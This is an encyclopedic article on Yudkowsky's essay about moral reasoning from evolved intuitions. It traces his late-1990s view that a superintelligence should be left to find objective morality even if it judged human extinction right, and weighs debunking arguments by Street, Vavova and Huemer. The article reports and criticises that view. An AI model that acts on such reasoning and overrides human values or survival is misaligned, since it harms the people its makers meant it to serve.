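# "Could Anything Be Right?": Eliezer Yudkowsky on moral reasoning from evolved intuitions

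## The essay and the mistake it corrects

*Could Anything Be Right?* is a short essay on the foundations of morality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI). He published it on 18 July 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. The essay is about a person who distrusts all of his moral feelings because evolution produced them, and concludes that he knows nothing about right and wrong. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can reason about morality from that position, and that the sensible course is to start from those feelings and correct them. When LessWrong's readers revisited the old posts in 2012, the rerun of the essay included a summary from the site's wiki: you already know quite a bit about morality,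 imperfectly, and that gives you somewhere to start.

The essay is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them. Yudkowsky illustrated the term later the same month in *Changing Your Metaethics* (2008), where "Killing people is wrong" is a moral claim and "You shouldn't kill people because God prohibited it" is a metaethical one. People who agree completely that murder is wrong can still disagree completely about what makes it wrong. A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right or wrong, better or worse, which seems true before anyone gives an argument for it. For example, someone who sees a child on a railway track with a train coming judges at once that the child should come off the track. The question is what that judgement is worth once the person learns that natural selection shaped the brain that made it.

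Yudkowsky had several kinds of reader in mind, whom he lists in *Changing Your Metaethics*: people who fear that life is meaningless, people who think love is a delusion because real morality must mean spreading one's genes, and people who think unreturned kindness is evil because real morality must be selfish. He also wrote "Could Anything Be Right?" to his teenage self.

### What Eliezer1999 believed

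Yudkowsky calls this younger self "Eliezer1999". Eliezer1999 thought that killing people was probably wrong, but he was not sure and did not know what procedure would settle it. He felt he could not trust evolution, which had produced him, but he did trust intelligence. He believed that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, was bound to find the right answer because it was so intelligent. If the answer was that humanity should die out, he thought extinction was by definition what should happen, and he saw no virtue in resisting it.

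This is a form of mind-independent moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever any mind values or would come to value. On that view, human extinction could be a duty even if no human would ever agree that it was, after any amount of honest thought. Unlike many realists, Eliezer1999 did not trust his intuitions as a guide to such truths. He instead imagined what Yudkowsky later named a "ghost of perfect emptiness", meaning a mind with no built-in assumptions that would still reason its way to the truth. A simple example of the problem with this idea is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A mind without that rule, or anything like it, cannot be argued into adopting it, because it cannot get from the argument's premises to its conclusion.

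Yudkowsky had argued the character's position himself. He did so at length in the late 1990s, on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to carry humanity beyond its biological limits. In December 1998 Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, quoted him as distrusting the "built-in human goal system", a leftover from hunter-gatherer tribes that serves evolution's goals and not ours. Hughes answered that Yudkowsky's "pure logic" had come out of the same evolved brain. (Ten years later, a version of that reply became a step in Yudkowsky's own argument.) When another correspondent pressed the point in October 1999, Yudkowsky conceded that his intuitions came from evolved hardware too, but said that his intuitions about facts worked, while his moral ones were "as untrustworthy as anyone's".

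Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, disagreed with Yudkowsky in an exchange of 6 December 1998. Bostrom said he was not at all certain that a superintelligent machine would be moral. It might recognise what was good and have no motive to act on it, so he thought its makers should build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that programmers could get the values wrong, or define "human" so rigidly that the machine would keep people alive for ever in misery. He said they should instead build an AI that looked for correct answers, whatever those were. He added that making sure the AI would be kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing little children to death, and "with a much higher certainty of evil".

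That last remark is hard to reconcile with claiming ignorance. A person with no information about morality has no grounds for comparing anything to the torture of children, let alone for ranking moral claims by certainty.

Yudkowsky accepted the consequences for himself as well. In January 1999 he wrote that if sane machines and insane humans came into conflict, he would side with the machines. In March, asked how "Powers" (his word for superintelligent beings) would treat humanity, he gave fifty-fifty odds and still thought the risk better than any alternative. The same day he told another list member that neither of them would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth from any starting ideas. By September he was describing his motives more plainly, writing that "must find the truth", "stay alive" and "be happy" were all emotional whims, and that the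 first was the strongest in him. Yudkowsky (1999) was gentler in public, telling readers of *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos was to become or create its successors.

### The argument from a blank slate

Yudkowsky based all this on an argument that he regarded as a formal result and set out for Bostrom on 24 February 1999. The argument was meant to show that a mind with no goals could reason its way to some.

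Suppose that either at least one goal has real value, with an unknown probability *p*, or every goal has a value of zero. Write *V(a)* for the value of an action *a* in the case where something matters. The expected value of *a* is then

*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0

and the difference between two actions *a* and *b* is *p* × (*V(a)* − *V(b)*). Unless *p* is zero, its size makes no difference to which action comes out ahead. So the mind can act as if something matters, without knowing what the something is or whether it exists. Now add a general rule, that thinking about a goal is a useful means to it, and the mind has its first concrete aim: to think about the unknown goal. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls how he went on from there. Humans had argued about the meaning of life for so long that the problem was probably too hard for them, and therefore they needed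 a superintelligence to solve it.

On the mailing list, Dan Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the two cases leave out a third, in which a goal has value only to the person who holds it. If such goals exist, actions can differ in value for that person even without any objective value, so the second term in the sum need not be zero.

Yudkowsky's own later criticism is harsher. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he points out that the cancelling works just as well if every outcome has a value of 100, which suggests to him that he had been treating value as a substance that things contain more or less of. He had also thought of "should" as a pure force that would compel any mind that derived it. His worse error was to assume, without noticing, that an argument with this force would be what humans mean by "right". Nothing in the calculation supports that assumption. Even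 if some chain of logic did move every possible mind to act, that wouldn't settle whether the act was good.

### How he gave it up

The change began in 2000 when, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding his new Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was presumably one of them. On Yudkowsky's premises, nothing is right in a meaningless world, including respecting what people want. Still, he did not like taking Atkins's money on those terms, and he could see that people with such preferences had a reason to oppose his project. So he set out to design a fallback morality that would apply only if the superintelligence found no objective one. This addressed a gap that Fabulich had pointed out the year before.

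Yudkowsky thought of it as a small patch. But to write a morality into a machine, he had to specify that morality in detail and could no longer leave that to the machine.

Yudkowsky wrote these accounts from memory, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he warns that he does not trust his reconstruction and could not bear to reread his old writing. He also labels his past self inconsistently, attributing the view to "Eliezer1997" in the later posts and to "Eliezer1999" in the essay. On the main points, though, his messages and web pages from the time match his account. In September 2000 he reported that, unlike two years before, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), a manifesto he last revised in April 2001, contains both the old and new attitudes. He wrote there that if superintelligences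 broke humanity up for spare atoms, perhaps they would be right and we would be wrong. But if no objective morality existed, he would choose a future of endless growth for every human being.

By January 2002 Yudkowsky was close to the essay's position. He told the list that our evolved machinery for arguing about morality and choosing between moralities matters more than the set of morals in our genes, and added that he really had to update the FAQ. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that it was in late 2002 that he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what was wrong with them.

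### Where the essay stands in the series

The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* lists 38 posts, most of them published between 20 June and 22 August 2008, and the essay is the 19th. Yudkowsky does not say what he thinks "right" means until the 26th, "The Meaning of Right". The essay is therefore preparation for that account, and it relies on earlier posts without explaining them. Four of these matter most, and in *Changing Your Metaethics* he summarizes what he wanted readers to take from each.

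- From "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (2nd), that no moral argument can persuade every possible mind, because a mind with nothing in it for the argument to work on will no more respond than a rock would.
- From "The Moral Void" (5th), that if your theory of morality stopped telling you to save lives you could pull the child off the tracks anyway.
- From "The Genetic Fallacy" (13th), that the cause of a belief or a feeling is one matter and its justification another.
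- From "The Gift We Give To Tomorrow" (18th), that love had to come into existence somehow, and that an unpleasant evolutionary origin does not make it worth less.

Yudkowsky also included the essay in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which collects his posts from 2006 to 2009. The online edition reproduces it almost word for word, adding a footnote for an example he borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The book changes the order, placing the essay straight after "Changing Your Metaethics", the 24th post in the blog series. Readers of the book therefore have that digest fresh in mind, while blog readers in July 2008 had to remember the posts themselves. The series overlaps with two of the book's parts, "Value Theory" and "Seeing with Fresh Eyes", according to the Alignment Forum's page *Metaethics* (2018).

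### The argument in five steps

The essay moves between memoir and argument, and Yudkowsky does not number his points. In order, they come to this:

1. Total ignorance of morality has no subject. Someone who does not know what is right, or how to find out, or what would count as finding out, has given the word "right" no meaning, and so has not managed to be ignorant *of* anything.
2. Nor can that person hand the question to a machine. A programmer who knows nothing about morality has no reason to expect one program rather than another to compute it, and a superintelligence is still a program that somebody has to choose.
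3. A morality that no human being could perceive, or want, or come to accept through any argument has no claim to the name. It would be like a stone tablet that commands murder and offers no justification.
4. To reject every intuition because evolution produced it is to reject the grounds for doing so. The thought that evolution is a poor source of morality is itself a moral judgement, and an evolved brain makes it.
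5. So begin with what you have and revise it. The intuitions a person already holds, and the ways in which he or she already responds to moral arguments, are the starting point. That joy is better than sorrow, other things being equal, can go in for now, and later reflection may throw it out.

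## Why total ignorance of morality leaves nothing to look for

The first three steps of the argument concern a person with no information about morality. Hardly anyone is in that position. Eliezer1999 thought that killing was probably wrong, so he wasn't in it either, but he described himself as if he were, and his plan to leave the question of what is right to a machine depended on that description.

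### Beavers, snakes and wakalixes

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky credits Davidson with observing that someone who thinks "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds as adults has no beliefs about beavers, true or false, because a person must have some true beliefs about a subject to be wrong about it.

Yudkowsky probably learned of the beaver example through a newspaper. Richard Rorty, a philosopher sympathetic to Davidson, wrote about Davidson in the *Boston Globe* in October 2003. Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Rorty on Davidson and Descartes*, pointed readers of the blog Crooked Timber to the article. Readers' comments there mention a "beaver" example and white rodents on top of sand dunes.

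In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) makes the same point about snakes. To wonder whether you are seeing a black snake, you must already believe a good deal, such as that snakes are animals, that they have no feet and that they are smaller than mountains. You don't need any fixed list of beliefs, and any particular one of yours may be false. But if most of what you believed about "snakes" were false, your belief that you were seeing one would not be about snakes. Davidson's reason is that a thought gets its content partly from its connections to other thoughts. It also gets content from its causes. If a speaker holds a sentence true when it rains and not otherwise, an interpreter's best reading is that the sentence means it is raining.

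The reasoning about "snake" also applies to "right". Someone who wonders whether it is right to lie to a dying friend can usually name considerations that would bear on the answer. Yudkowsky argues that if they had no such considerations, and no idea how to look for any, "I don't know what is right" would mean no more than "I don't know what is wakalixes". "Wakalixes" is a nonsense word, so nothing could count for or against a claim about it, and there is nothing for the speaker to be ignorant of.

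The knowledge that gives a word its meaning can be implicit. Yudkowsky's example is a scientist who has read some Karl Popper and thinks she knows what evidence is. She then learns the proofs behind Bayesian probability, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs, and changes her definition. She had no explicit idea beforehand that such a proof could exist, but her brain was already disposed to find it persuasive. Similarly, a person can sensibly say that he doesn't know what morality is but will know it when he sees it, as long as he doesn't also claim to have no information about it.

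So either Eliezer1999 meant roughly what other people mean by "right" and had some true beliefs about it, or he was not wondering about anything. The argument doesn't show which of his beliefs were true.

Davidson applied the argument to values. He held that we can work out what a stranger wants only by assuming that the stranger mostly wants what we would want in the presence of the same things. Two people can therefore disagree about values only if they share many of them. He expected enlightened people who fully understood one another to agree on their basic values. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, grants Davidson's theory of mind but argues that it secures agreement only on a limited core of values, those without which we could not see the stranger as acting for reasons at all. On his view, an indefinite range of other judgements, including typical moral ones,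 may have no settled truth value. Davidson himself thought questions of fairness and justice lay far from that core. His argument therefore gives little support to any particular moral belief, such as that killing is wrong.

### Referring to what you do not understand

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Kripke imagined someone whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. The speaker's one belief would then be false, but "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of people going back to Gödel himself. In Putnam's best-known example, nobody in 1700 knew that water was H₂O, but the word "water" already referred to H₂O, because people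 used it for whatever was in their rivers and wells. Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms, because he could rely on people who could tell them apart.

If Kripke and Putnam are right, the beaver example fails as it stands, because someone who learned the word "beaver" from a trapper and then imagined white giants in the desert has false beliefs about beavers.

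Philosophers have also used the example of water in ethics. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on metaethics notes that a person can know a liquid is water and still wonder whether it is H₂O, although being water and being H₂O are the same thing. Likewise, people who use the word "goodness" correctly could be surprised by what goodness turns out to be. Eliezer1999 may have had the right word without knowing what it referred to, like a Londoner in 1700 talking about water.

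But something has to fix what "right" refers to, as the rivers and wells did for "water". Sample cases could do this, such as pulling a child off the railway tracks or keeping a promise to a friend. "Right" would then refer to whatever most of the samples have in common, and a person could be deeply ignorant of what that is. But to choose the samples, he has to trust that his moral intuitions are mostly right, and Eliezer1999 refused to do that. He couldn't rely on other people either, as Putnam did with elms, because they have the same kind of evolved brain and he distrusted their intuitions for the same reason as his own.

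Without trusting anybody's judgement, he could have taken "right" to mean whatever causes people to call acts right. But the cause might be that those acts once held bands of hunter-gatherers together, and he would have said this wasn't what he was looking for. Mind-independent moral truths may have had no effect on what people say.

A description of what rightness does would have suited Eliezer1999 better. Suppose "right" means whatever every agent has most reason to do, regardless of what it wants. A reader suggested something similar in the essay's comments. The reader wrote that an agent that has to decide what to do is already asking a "should" question, and that a "morally empty philosopher" could make progress on such questions without wanting anything for its own sake. For example, the philosopher could work out which choice is better for people who want money. Eliezer1999 had a notion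 of this sort, since he thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that derived it. He could therefore wonder what was right without having an intuition about any particular act.

Still, he would not have been totally ignorant, because he would have known what an answer had to do. Yudkowsky is arguing against someone who knows as little about the structure of morality as about its content, and the first step succeeds against that person. It does not succeed against someone who knows what role rightness plays but has no idea which acts are right.

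### The regress of procedures

Such a person might still hope that a machine could find out which acts are right. In his second step, Yudkowsky considers the programmer who would have to build it. If the programmer doesn't know what is right, the machine needs a procedure for discovering it. If the programmer doesn't know that procedure either, the machine needs a procedure for discovering the procedure, and so on. Each machine can write its successor, but somebody has to write the first one without knowing what is right or how to find out.

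Yudkowsky quotes Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with him on AI, as saying that we run a program only when we don't know its output but do know an important fact about it. When you enter 37 × 54 on a calculator, you may not know that 1,998 will come up, but you know that the result will be the product. A commenter objected that people also run programs to get things done, such as printing the numbers from 1 to 100 down the side of a page. The commenter is right that we sometimes run programs whose output we already know. But the person printing the numbers still knows something important about the output, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on that part of the remark.

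Eliezer1999 thought that even a ghost of perfect emptiness would see that it ought to think about morality. Yudkowsky replies that thinking means running some particular computation. Before a machine can decide to think, it must know of a computation more likely than a Ouija board to give the answer, and it must know how to read the result.

To support this, he appeals to the "no-free-lunch" theorems of computer science, which he takes to mean that in a completely random universe no plan is better on average than any other. The first commenter replied that a theorem about such a universe would be of no use, since ours is not completely random. The commenter wrote that the theorems instead average over all goals. This is close to the standard result, which is that if every possible way of scoring a finite list of options is given equal weight, any two methods of searching the list for a high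 score do equally well on average, provided that neither checks an option twice.

The correction supports Yudkowsky's argument, because order in the physical world doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to evaluate what happens in it.

A small example makes the point without the theorems. There are two acts, A and B, and each is either right or wrong. That gives four possible moralities. If they are equally likely, each act has a 1/2 chance of being right. Now suppose a lamp may light up, and that it is just as likely to do so under any of the four moralities. When it lights, the probabilities stay where they were. Suppose instead that the lamp is 90% reliable about A, so that it lights with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if A is wrong. When this lamp lights, the probability that A is right becomes

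(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

| | Before the lamp lights | After a lamp equally likely under all four | After a lamp 90% reliable about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B right | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A right, B wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A wrong, B right | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A wrong, B wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance that A is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that B is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

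To use the second lamp, you have to know that it is reliable, and that is already moral knowledge, because it links a light to the rightness of an act. Suppose you knew only that the lamp was either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, with equal chances. Then the probability that A is right would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is still 0.5. You could use another lamp to find out which kind you had, but only if you knew that the other lamp was reliable, which is the regress Yudkowsky describes. The same problem applies to the advice to think about morality, because the act of thinking about morality is itself as likely to be wrong as right.

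Greater intelligence only helps a machine draw more out of evidence that bears on a question, and under these assumptions no evidence bears on what counts as an improvement. A sufficiently bright machine therefore would not work this out on its own, as one commenter believed it would. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry makes a related point about human reasoning. If David Hume and G. E. Moore were right about the gap between facts and values, non-moral evidence can never settle a moral question unless we assume a principle that connects them.

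So a person who wants to learn what is right must assume some link between evidence and morality, but the example doesn't require that link to be an evolved intuition. Suppose A and B are alike except for who performs them, and you accept the rule that such acts are both right or both wrong. This rule eliminates two of the four moralities, and the reliable lamp now raises the probability that B is right to 0.9, as it does for A. The rule is a formal constraint, and a philosopher might defend it without consulting anyone's feelings about either act. The equal starting probabilities are also an assumption, and someone could, for instance, give more weight to simpler moralities instead. Yudkowsky would answer that it takes an evolved brain to find any of these assumptions persuasive, but that is his fourth step, and it needs a separate argument.

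Programmers could also avoid the regress without a theory of morality. Another commenter expected the builders of the first AI to imitate their own minds, so that the machine would judge moral claims as humans do. Those builders would know where the standard behind the machine's output came from. They would also be trusting the human faculty that Eliezer1999 wanted to do without.

### The stone tablet

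The third step compares a morality wholly beyond human reach to a stone tablet that reads "Thou shalt murder" without justification. Yudkowsky would have liked to put this comparison to his teenage self as a question. It also rules out reaching such a morality indirectly, because people would never see an appealing argument even for adopting a procedure that led to it.

A reader named Kip Werking replied in the comments that this conflates two separate faults, since a morality can be unknowable without being arbitrary, or arbitrary without being unknowable. Werking saw no reason why morality should be knowable by definition, and thought it plausible that it might be entirely unknown, at least for a while. Werking argued that the problem with the tablet is that it is arbitrary, but that the intuitions Yudkowsky wants to count as moral are arbitrary too. In both cases we discover the moral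 content rather than choose it, and we just happen to find one in our DNA and the other on a stone.

Werking is right that the faults are separate, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the back of the tablet carries a complete and sound justification that is too long for any human to follow. The command is no longer arbitrary, but nobody can see why. Mathematicians sometimes accept a theorem in a similar position because a program they trust has checked the proof. Yudkowsky's question rules out even that, because trusting the checker means accepting a procedure. Still, it is no longer obvious that the tablet isn't morality, although clearly nobody would ever have a reason to think it was.

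Another reader denied that DNA and the tablet were on a par. Evolution might have gone differently, so our moral dispositions are arbitrary in that sense, but given how it did go they have a claim on us that no tablet has: "I can't abjure my own operating system." Werking's rejoinder left aside what anyone can or can't do. Being in our DNA, it ran, is neither sufficient nor necessary for being moral, and in this respect the tablet and the DNA are alike. Against the reader's answer as it stands, that seems correct. A man who can't rid himself of a craving for revenge has not learned that revenge is right. (Yudkowsky gave his own answer to the charge of arbitrariness later in the series.)

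Only a demand for an explanation remains of the third step, and it resembles an old one about God that the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry traces to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God commands acts because they are right, they are right independently of the command. If there is no independent standard, it is hard to see why God's commands have any special authority, and the power to punish disobedience doesn't supply it. Similarly, a believer in mind-independent moral truths has to explain what gives those truths authority over people who could never come to care about them. Eliezer1999 had no answer, though that doesn't prove there isn't one.

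### Error theory

Werking also complained that the essay ignored anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral truths, and recommended J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie defended an error theory. He argued that everyday value judgements are all false because they assume that there are values in the fabric of the world, and there are none. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry compares this to atheism, because an atheist understands talk of God's will but thinks it rests on a mistake. A commenter on the essay called Poke held much the same view, writing that morality looked almost exactly like superstition.

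On this view "right" is a meaningful word, like "witch" and unlike "wakalixes". A sceptic in the seventeenth century could know what "witch" meant and what would count as evidence of witchcraft, and still believe that there were no witches. Someone trying to discover which acts are right would be like an honest witch-finder, with a meaningful question but nothing to find.

Davidson's argument about snakes allows for the possibility that nothing has value. Davidson points out that the truths you need in order to think about snakes are general, such as that a snake would have no legs if there were one. These truths don't imply that any snakes exist. Eliezer1999's blank-slate argument also allowed for this possibility, giving a probability of 1 − *p* to the case in which every goal has a value of zero. The older Yudkowsky does not return to that case in the essay.

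Davidson tried to answer Mackie with a thought experiment from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined one world with values built into its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied that the difference matters to philosophy, though not to our everyday evaluations. Davidson answered that if all our value judgements were false, this ought to matter to everyone, and since it evidently doesn't, it doesn't matter to philosophy either. He thought that asking where values are was confused, because properties such as weight and colour have no location either. In his view, we learn "good" and "wrong" as we learn other words, by hearing people apply them to things, and we thereby learn that they apply to things of that sort.

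The last point is weaker than it looks, because people learned "witch" in the same way. They heard their neighbours call actual women witches, and the neighbours were wrong every time, because the word implied magical powers that nobody had.

So the dispute is over whether "right" carries a comparable claim. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that an error theorist has to show both that moral thought has the presuppositions in question and that they are untenable, and that both claims have met a lot of resistance. Yudkowsky agrees with Mackie that no demands bind every possible mind, but he has to deny that "right" ever referred to such demands. If it didn't, their absence doesn't make "killing is wrong" false.

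## Whether evolved intuitions can judge themselves

Eliezer1999 claimed ignorance because evolution had produced his moral intuitions. Yudkowsky replies in *Could Anything Be Right?* that if you discard everything evolution gave you, you discard your whole brain, including whatever might recognise a good moral argument. You also discard the intuition that made you distrust evolution.

The remark about the whole brain does not apply to Eliezer1999, who trusted his intuitions about facts and rejected only the moral ones, but the remark about distrust does. Biologists can tell us that natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. To conclude that selection is a poor source of morality, we also have to believe that leaving more descendants is not what makes an act right. As Yudkowsky argues in *The Meaning of Right*, someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for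 rejecting the rule "Do whatever maximizes inclusive genetic fitness", or even "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who rejects those rules is therefore claiming to know something about morality.

### What a debunker may assume

Eliezer1999 was relying on the argument that moral beliefs are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without regard to their truth. Philosophers now call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Sharon Street gave it a form that philosophers still discuss in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against mind-independent realism about everything we call good or think we have reason to do, not just about morality.

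Street begins with how natural selection has influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Chimpanzees seem to feel something similar towards others that have groomed them or shared food. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's offspring, and the mothers wouldn't resent them for long.

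A realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths. Suppose there is no relation. Then selection has pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat meant to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive by luck but probably won't, and likewise most of our value judgements are probably wrong. Reflection can't correct them, because we can only test value judgements against other value judgements, which have the same origin.

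Street thinks it is poor science to say instead that there is a relation, and that our ancestors did better because they could perceive moral truths. Parents who felt they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not the feeling was true. This account is simpler, since it needs no moral truths. It also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which few realists would want to attribute to perceiving a moral truth.

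Street finds it far-fetched that we know nothing about value, so she gives up realism, whereas Eliezer1999 kept his realism and accepted that we know nothing about value. Her dilemma doesn't apply to views on which moral truths depend on what we value, but it does apply to realists who identify goodness with some natural property, if they think that the identity would hold whatever anybody valued.

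Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) defends moral realists with an argument close to Yudkowsky's. A debunker might demand a reason to think our moral beliefs are true that doesn't rely on any of those beliefs. We have none, but we have no such reason to trust our senses either, and if we stop trusting those we lose the theory of evolution too. So the debunker needs positive evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken, which requires the premise that true moral beliefs differ from the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. Most of us accept this premise because we think, for example, that racial discrimination is wrong even if suspicion of unfamiliar-looking people was once useful. But a debunker who doubts every moral belief can't appeal to the belief that discrimination is wrong. For all they know, morality "could be about anything", including having as many grandchildren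 as possible. If the debunker lets us keep a few moral beliefs, we can reply that pain is bad and survival is good, and that selection led us to believe both.

Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to draw his reader away from mind-independent realism, while Vavova uses it to protect realists. She claims only that the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs gives us no good reason to think them false, not that they are true. In her view, debunking arguments get weaker as they target more of our beliefs. She contrasts the evolutionary argument with studies in which people favoured job candidates with typically white names over candidates with typically black names and identical CVs. We can recognise the mistake in those studies because we can keep the rest of our beliefs about fair hiring while we examine it.

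Eliezer1999, however, claimed only that his intuitions gave him no information, which is weaker than claiming they were mistaken. If our ancestors would have ended up with the same feelings whatever the moral truths were, our intuitions are as uninformative as the lamp that was equally likely to light up under every morality. This argument assumes that moral truths played no part in shaping our brains, but that is an assumption about what kind of thing moral truths are, not about which acts are right. Vavova recognises a related demand, that realists explain why our beliefs should match the truth at all. She says it may be legitimate but is more general than the evolutionary argument, and leaves it for elsewhere. Yudkowsky's fourth step doesn't meet this demand either.

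A sceptic can also argue from our moral beliefs without holding any. Mathematicians often assume a claim in order to refute it. Early set theory had an axiom that, roughly, every condition defines a set. Michael Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, observes that it still seems right to people who know that it leads to paradoxes. Bertrand Russell didn't have to believe the axiom to derive a contradiction from it. Similarly, the sceptic can start by assuming that our moral intuitions are reliable. One of them is that a process which rewards leaving descendants is a poor guide to right and wrong. Since that process produced all our moral intuitions, the sceptic concludes that they are not reliable. Objecting that this argument relies on an evolved intuition doesn't defeat it, because the sceptic assumed the intuition was reliable only to derive a contradiction.

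The sceptic relies on too few of our intuitions. Taken together, they don't imply that evolution is a worthless guide. Evolution gave us love for our children, which we judge good, and hostility to outsiders, which we judge bad. So by our own standards, some of our intuitions are unreliable, and we have to find out which.

### Reasoning in a loop

Yudkowsky's fifth step uses the very intuitions in question to do this, which looks circular. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he answers the same charge against beliefs about the physical world, such as the belief that the future will be like the past.

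Experience alone doesn't determine what to expect next, because the same evidence can support different predictions under different starting assumptions. Suppose you draw three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If someone picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and made it the chance of red on every draw, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn instead started with ten red balls and ten white ones, and you didn't put any back, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7/11. Yudkowsky also imagines minds which believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they give its past failures as the reason.

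Yudkowsky's own answer is that expecting regularity has usually worked, that a simple universe would explain why, and that natural selection could have produced a brain able to notice this. He reaches this answer using the brain whose reliability is in question. He sees no alternative, since even if he trusted a computer program instead, his brain would have made that decision.

Yudkowsky distinguishes this from circular reasoning by imagining a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nobody could explain how the sheet came to be right about helium, so if it were right, that would be a coincidence. There is at least a plausible explanation of how the brain could come to be right, because selection would have removed animals that were hopeless at learning from experience.

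The other difference is that a reflective loop exempts no belief from criticism. Someone who trusts the Bible because it says it is God's word has to admit that any doubt about the book also applies to that claim. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their faith are still believers when they notice that nobody is answering their prayers. They don't first empty their minds of religion. A commenter on the essay compared moral reasoning to repairing a ship under sail, where you replace one rotten plank at a time and never fully trust any plank, even a new one.

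### Where the comparison with science breaks down

Yudkowsky compares moral reasoning to the development of science. Hunter-gatherers had no explicit theory of evidence, but they had an instinctive notion of truth, and people built science by repeatedly appealing to it. He argues that if that notion had been badly flawed, nobody could have corrected it, because the idea of science would have sounded pointless. In his view, moral reasoning likewise has to start from whatever seems right to us.

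The comparison describes the method well but gives much less reason to expect it to succeed. Street points out that an animal that failed to notice a fire or a predator was likely to die, whereas moral truths pose no such physical danger. Huemer, who defends intuition as a source of objective moral knowledge, explains the difference in terms of means and ends. Factual beliefs help an animal get what it wants, so accurate ones are usually useful. Values determine what it wants, and selection favours wanting whatever leads to offspring. An antelope does better if it is right about where the lions are. It also does better if it values its own survival, but this would be true even if its survival were worth nothing.

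If moral truths are mind-independent, Yudkowsky's own test therefore counts against our moral intuitions. We can't explain how they came to match such truths, and a match would be a coincidence, as it would be for the sheet of paper. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* he concedes that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after making their beliefs coherent, but replies that natural selection didn't generate ours at random. That reply supports our beliefs about predators, but in morality it shows only that selection pushed us in a particular direction and gives no evidence that the direction was right.

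One reader of the essay tried to repair the comparison by tracing both truth and morality back to what works, arguing that loving one's children and cooperating with one's peers helped tribes succeed. By the reader's own account, fighting the neighbours when necessary also helped, so what helped a tribe succeed was not necessarily right.

Yudkowsky can avoid this problem by defining rightness in terms of what human minds compute, so that there is no independent truth for our intuitions to get wrong. Without that definition, the comparison shows that we have to start from our intuitions but gives us little reason to think that they will lead us to the right conclusions.

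### Correcting an intuition

Huemer accepts that selection has biased our intuitions but remains a moral realist. He compares our intuitions to six witnesses who each saw a getaway car. Two independently report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective can still be fairly confident in the matching number because two witnesses are unlikely to agree by chance. Similarly, if only a third of our intuitions were accurate, we might recognize those by how they fit together.

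Huemer adds that the witnesses must be more reliable than chance and must not have colluded. Shared ancestry can have the same effect as collusion. The intuitions that my life, my children and my group matter most fit together well, and selection would explain this fit whether or not the intuitions were true.

He therefore wants to discount the intuitions most open to bias. These include ones that are peculiar to a single culture, favour the person who has them, or recommend behaviour likely to spread that person's genes, especially if they don't fit with the rest. Evidence of bias works differently from a moral argument. If I learn that biology or upbringing explains my feeling that incest is wrong, I have a reason not to rely on the feeling, but no reason to think that incest is permissible. I also don't need a moral premise to conclude that I shouldn't rely on the feeling, which suggests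 that Vavova asks too much of debunkers when she requires evidence of error.

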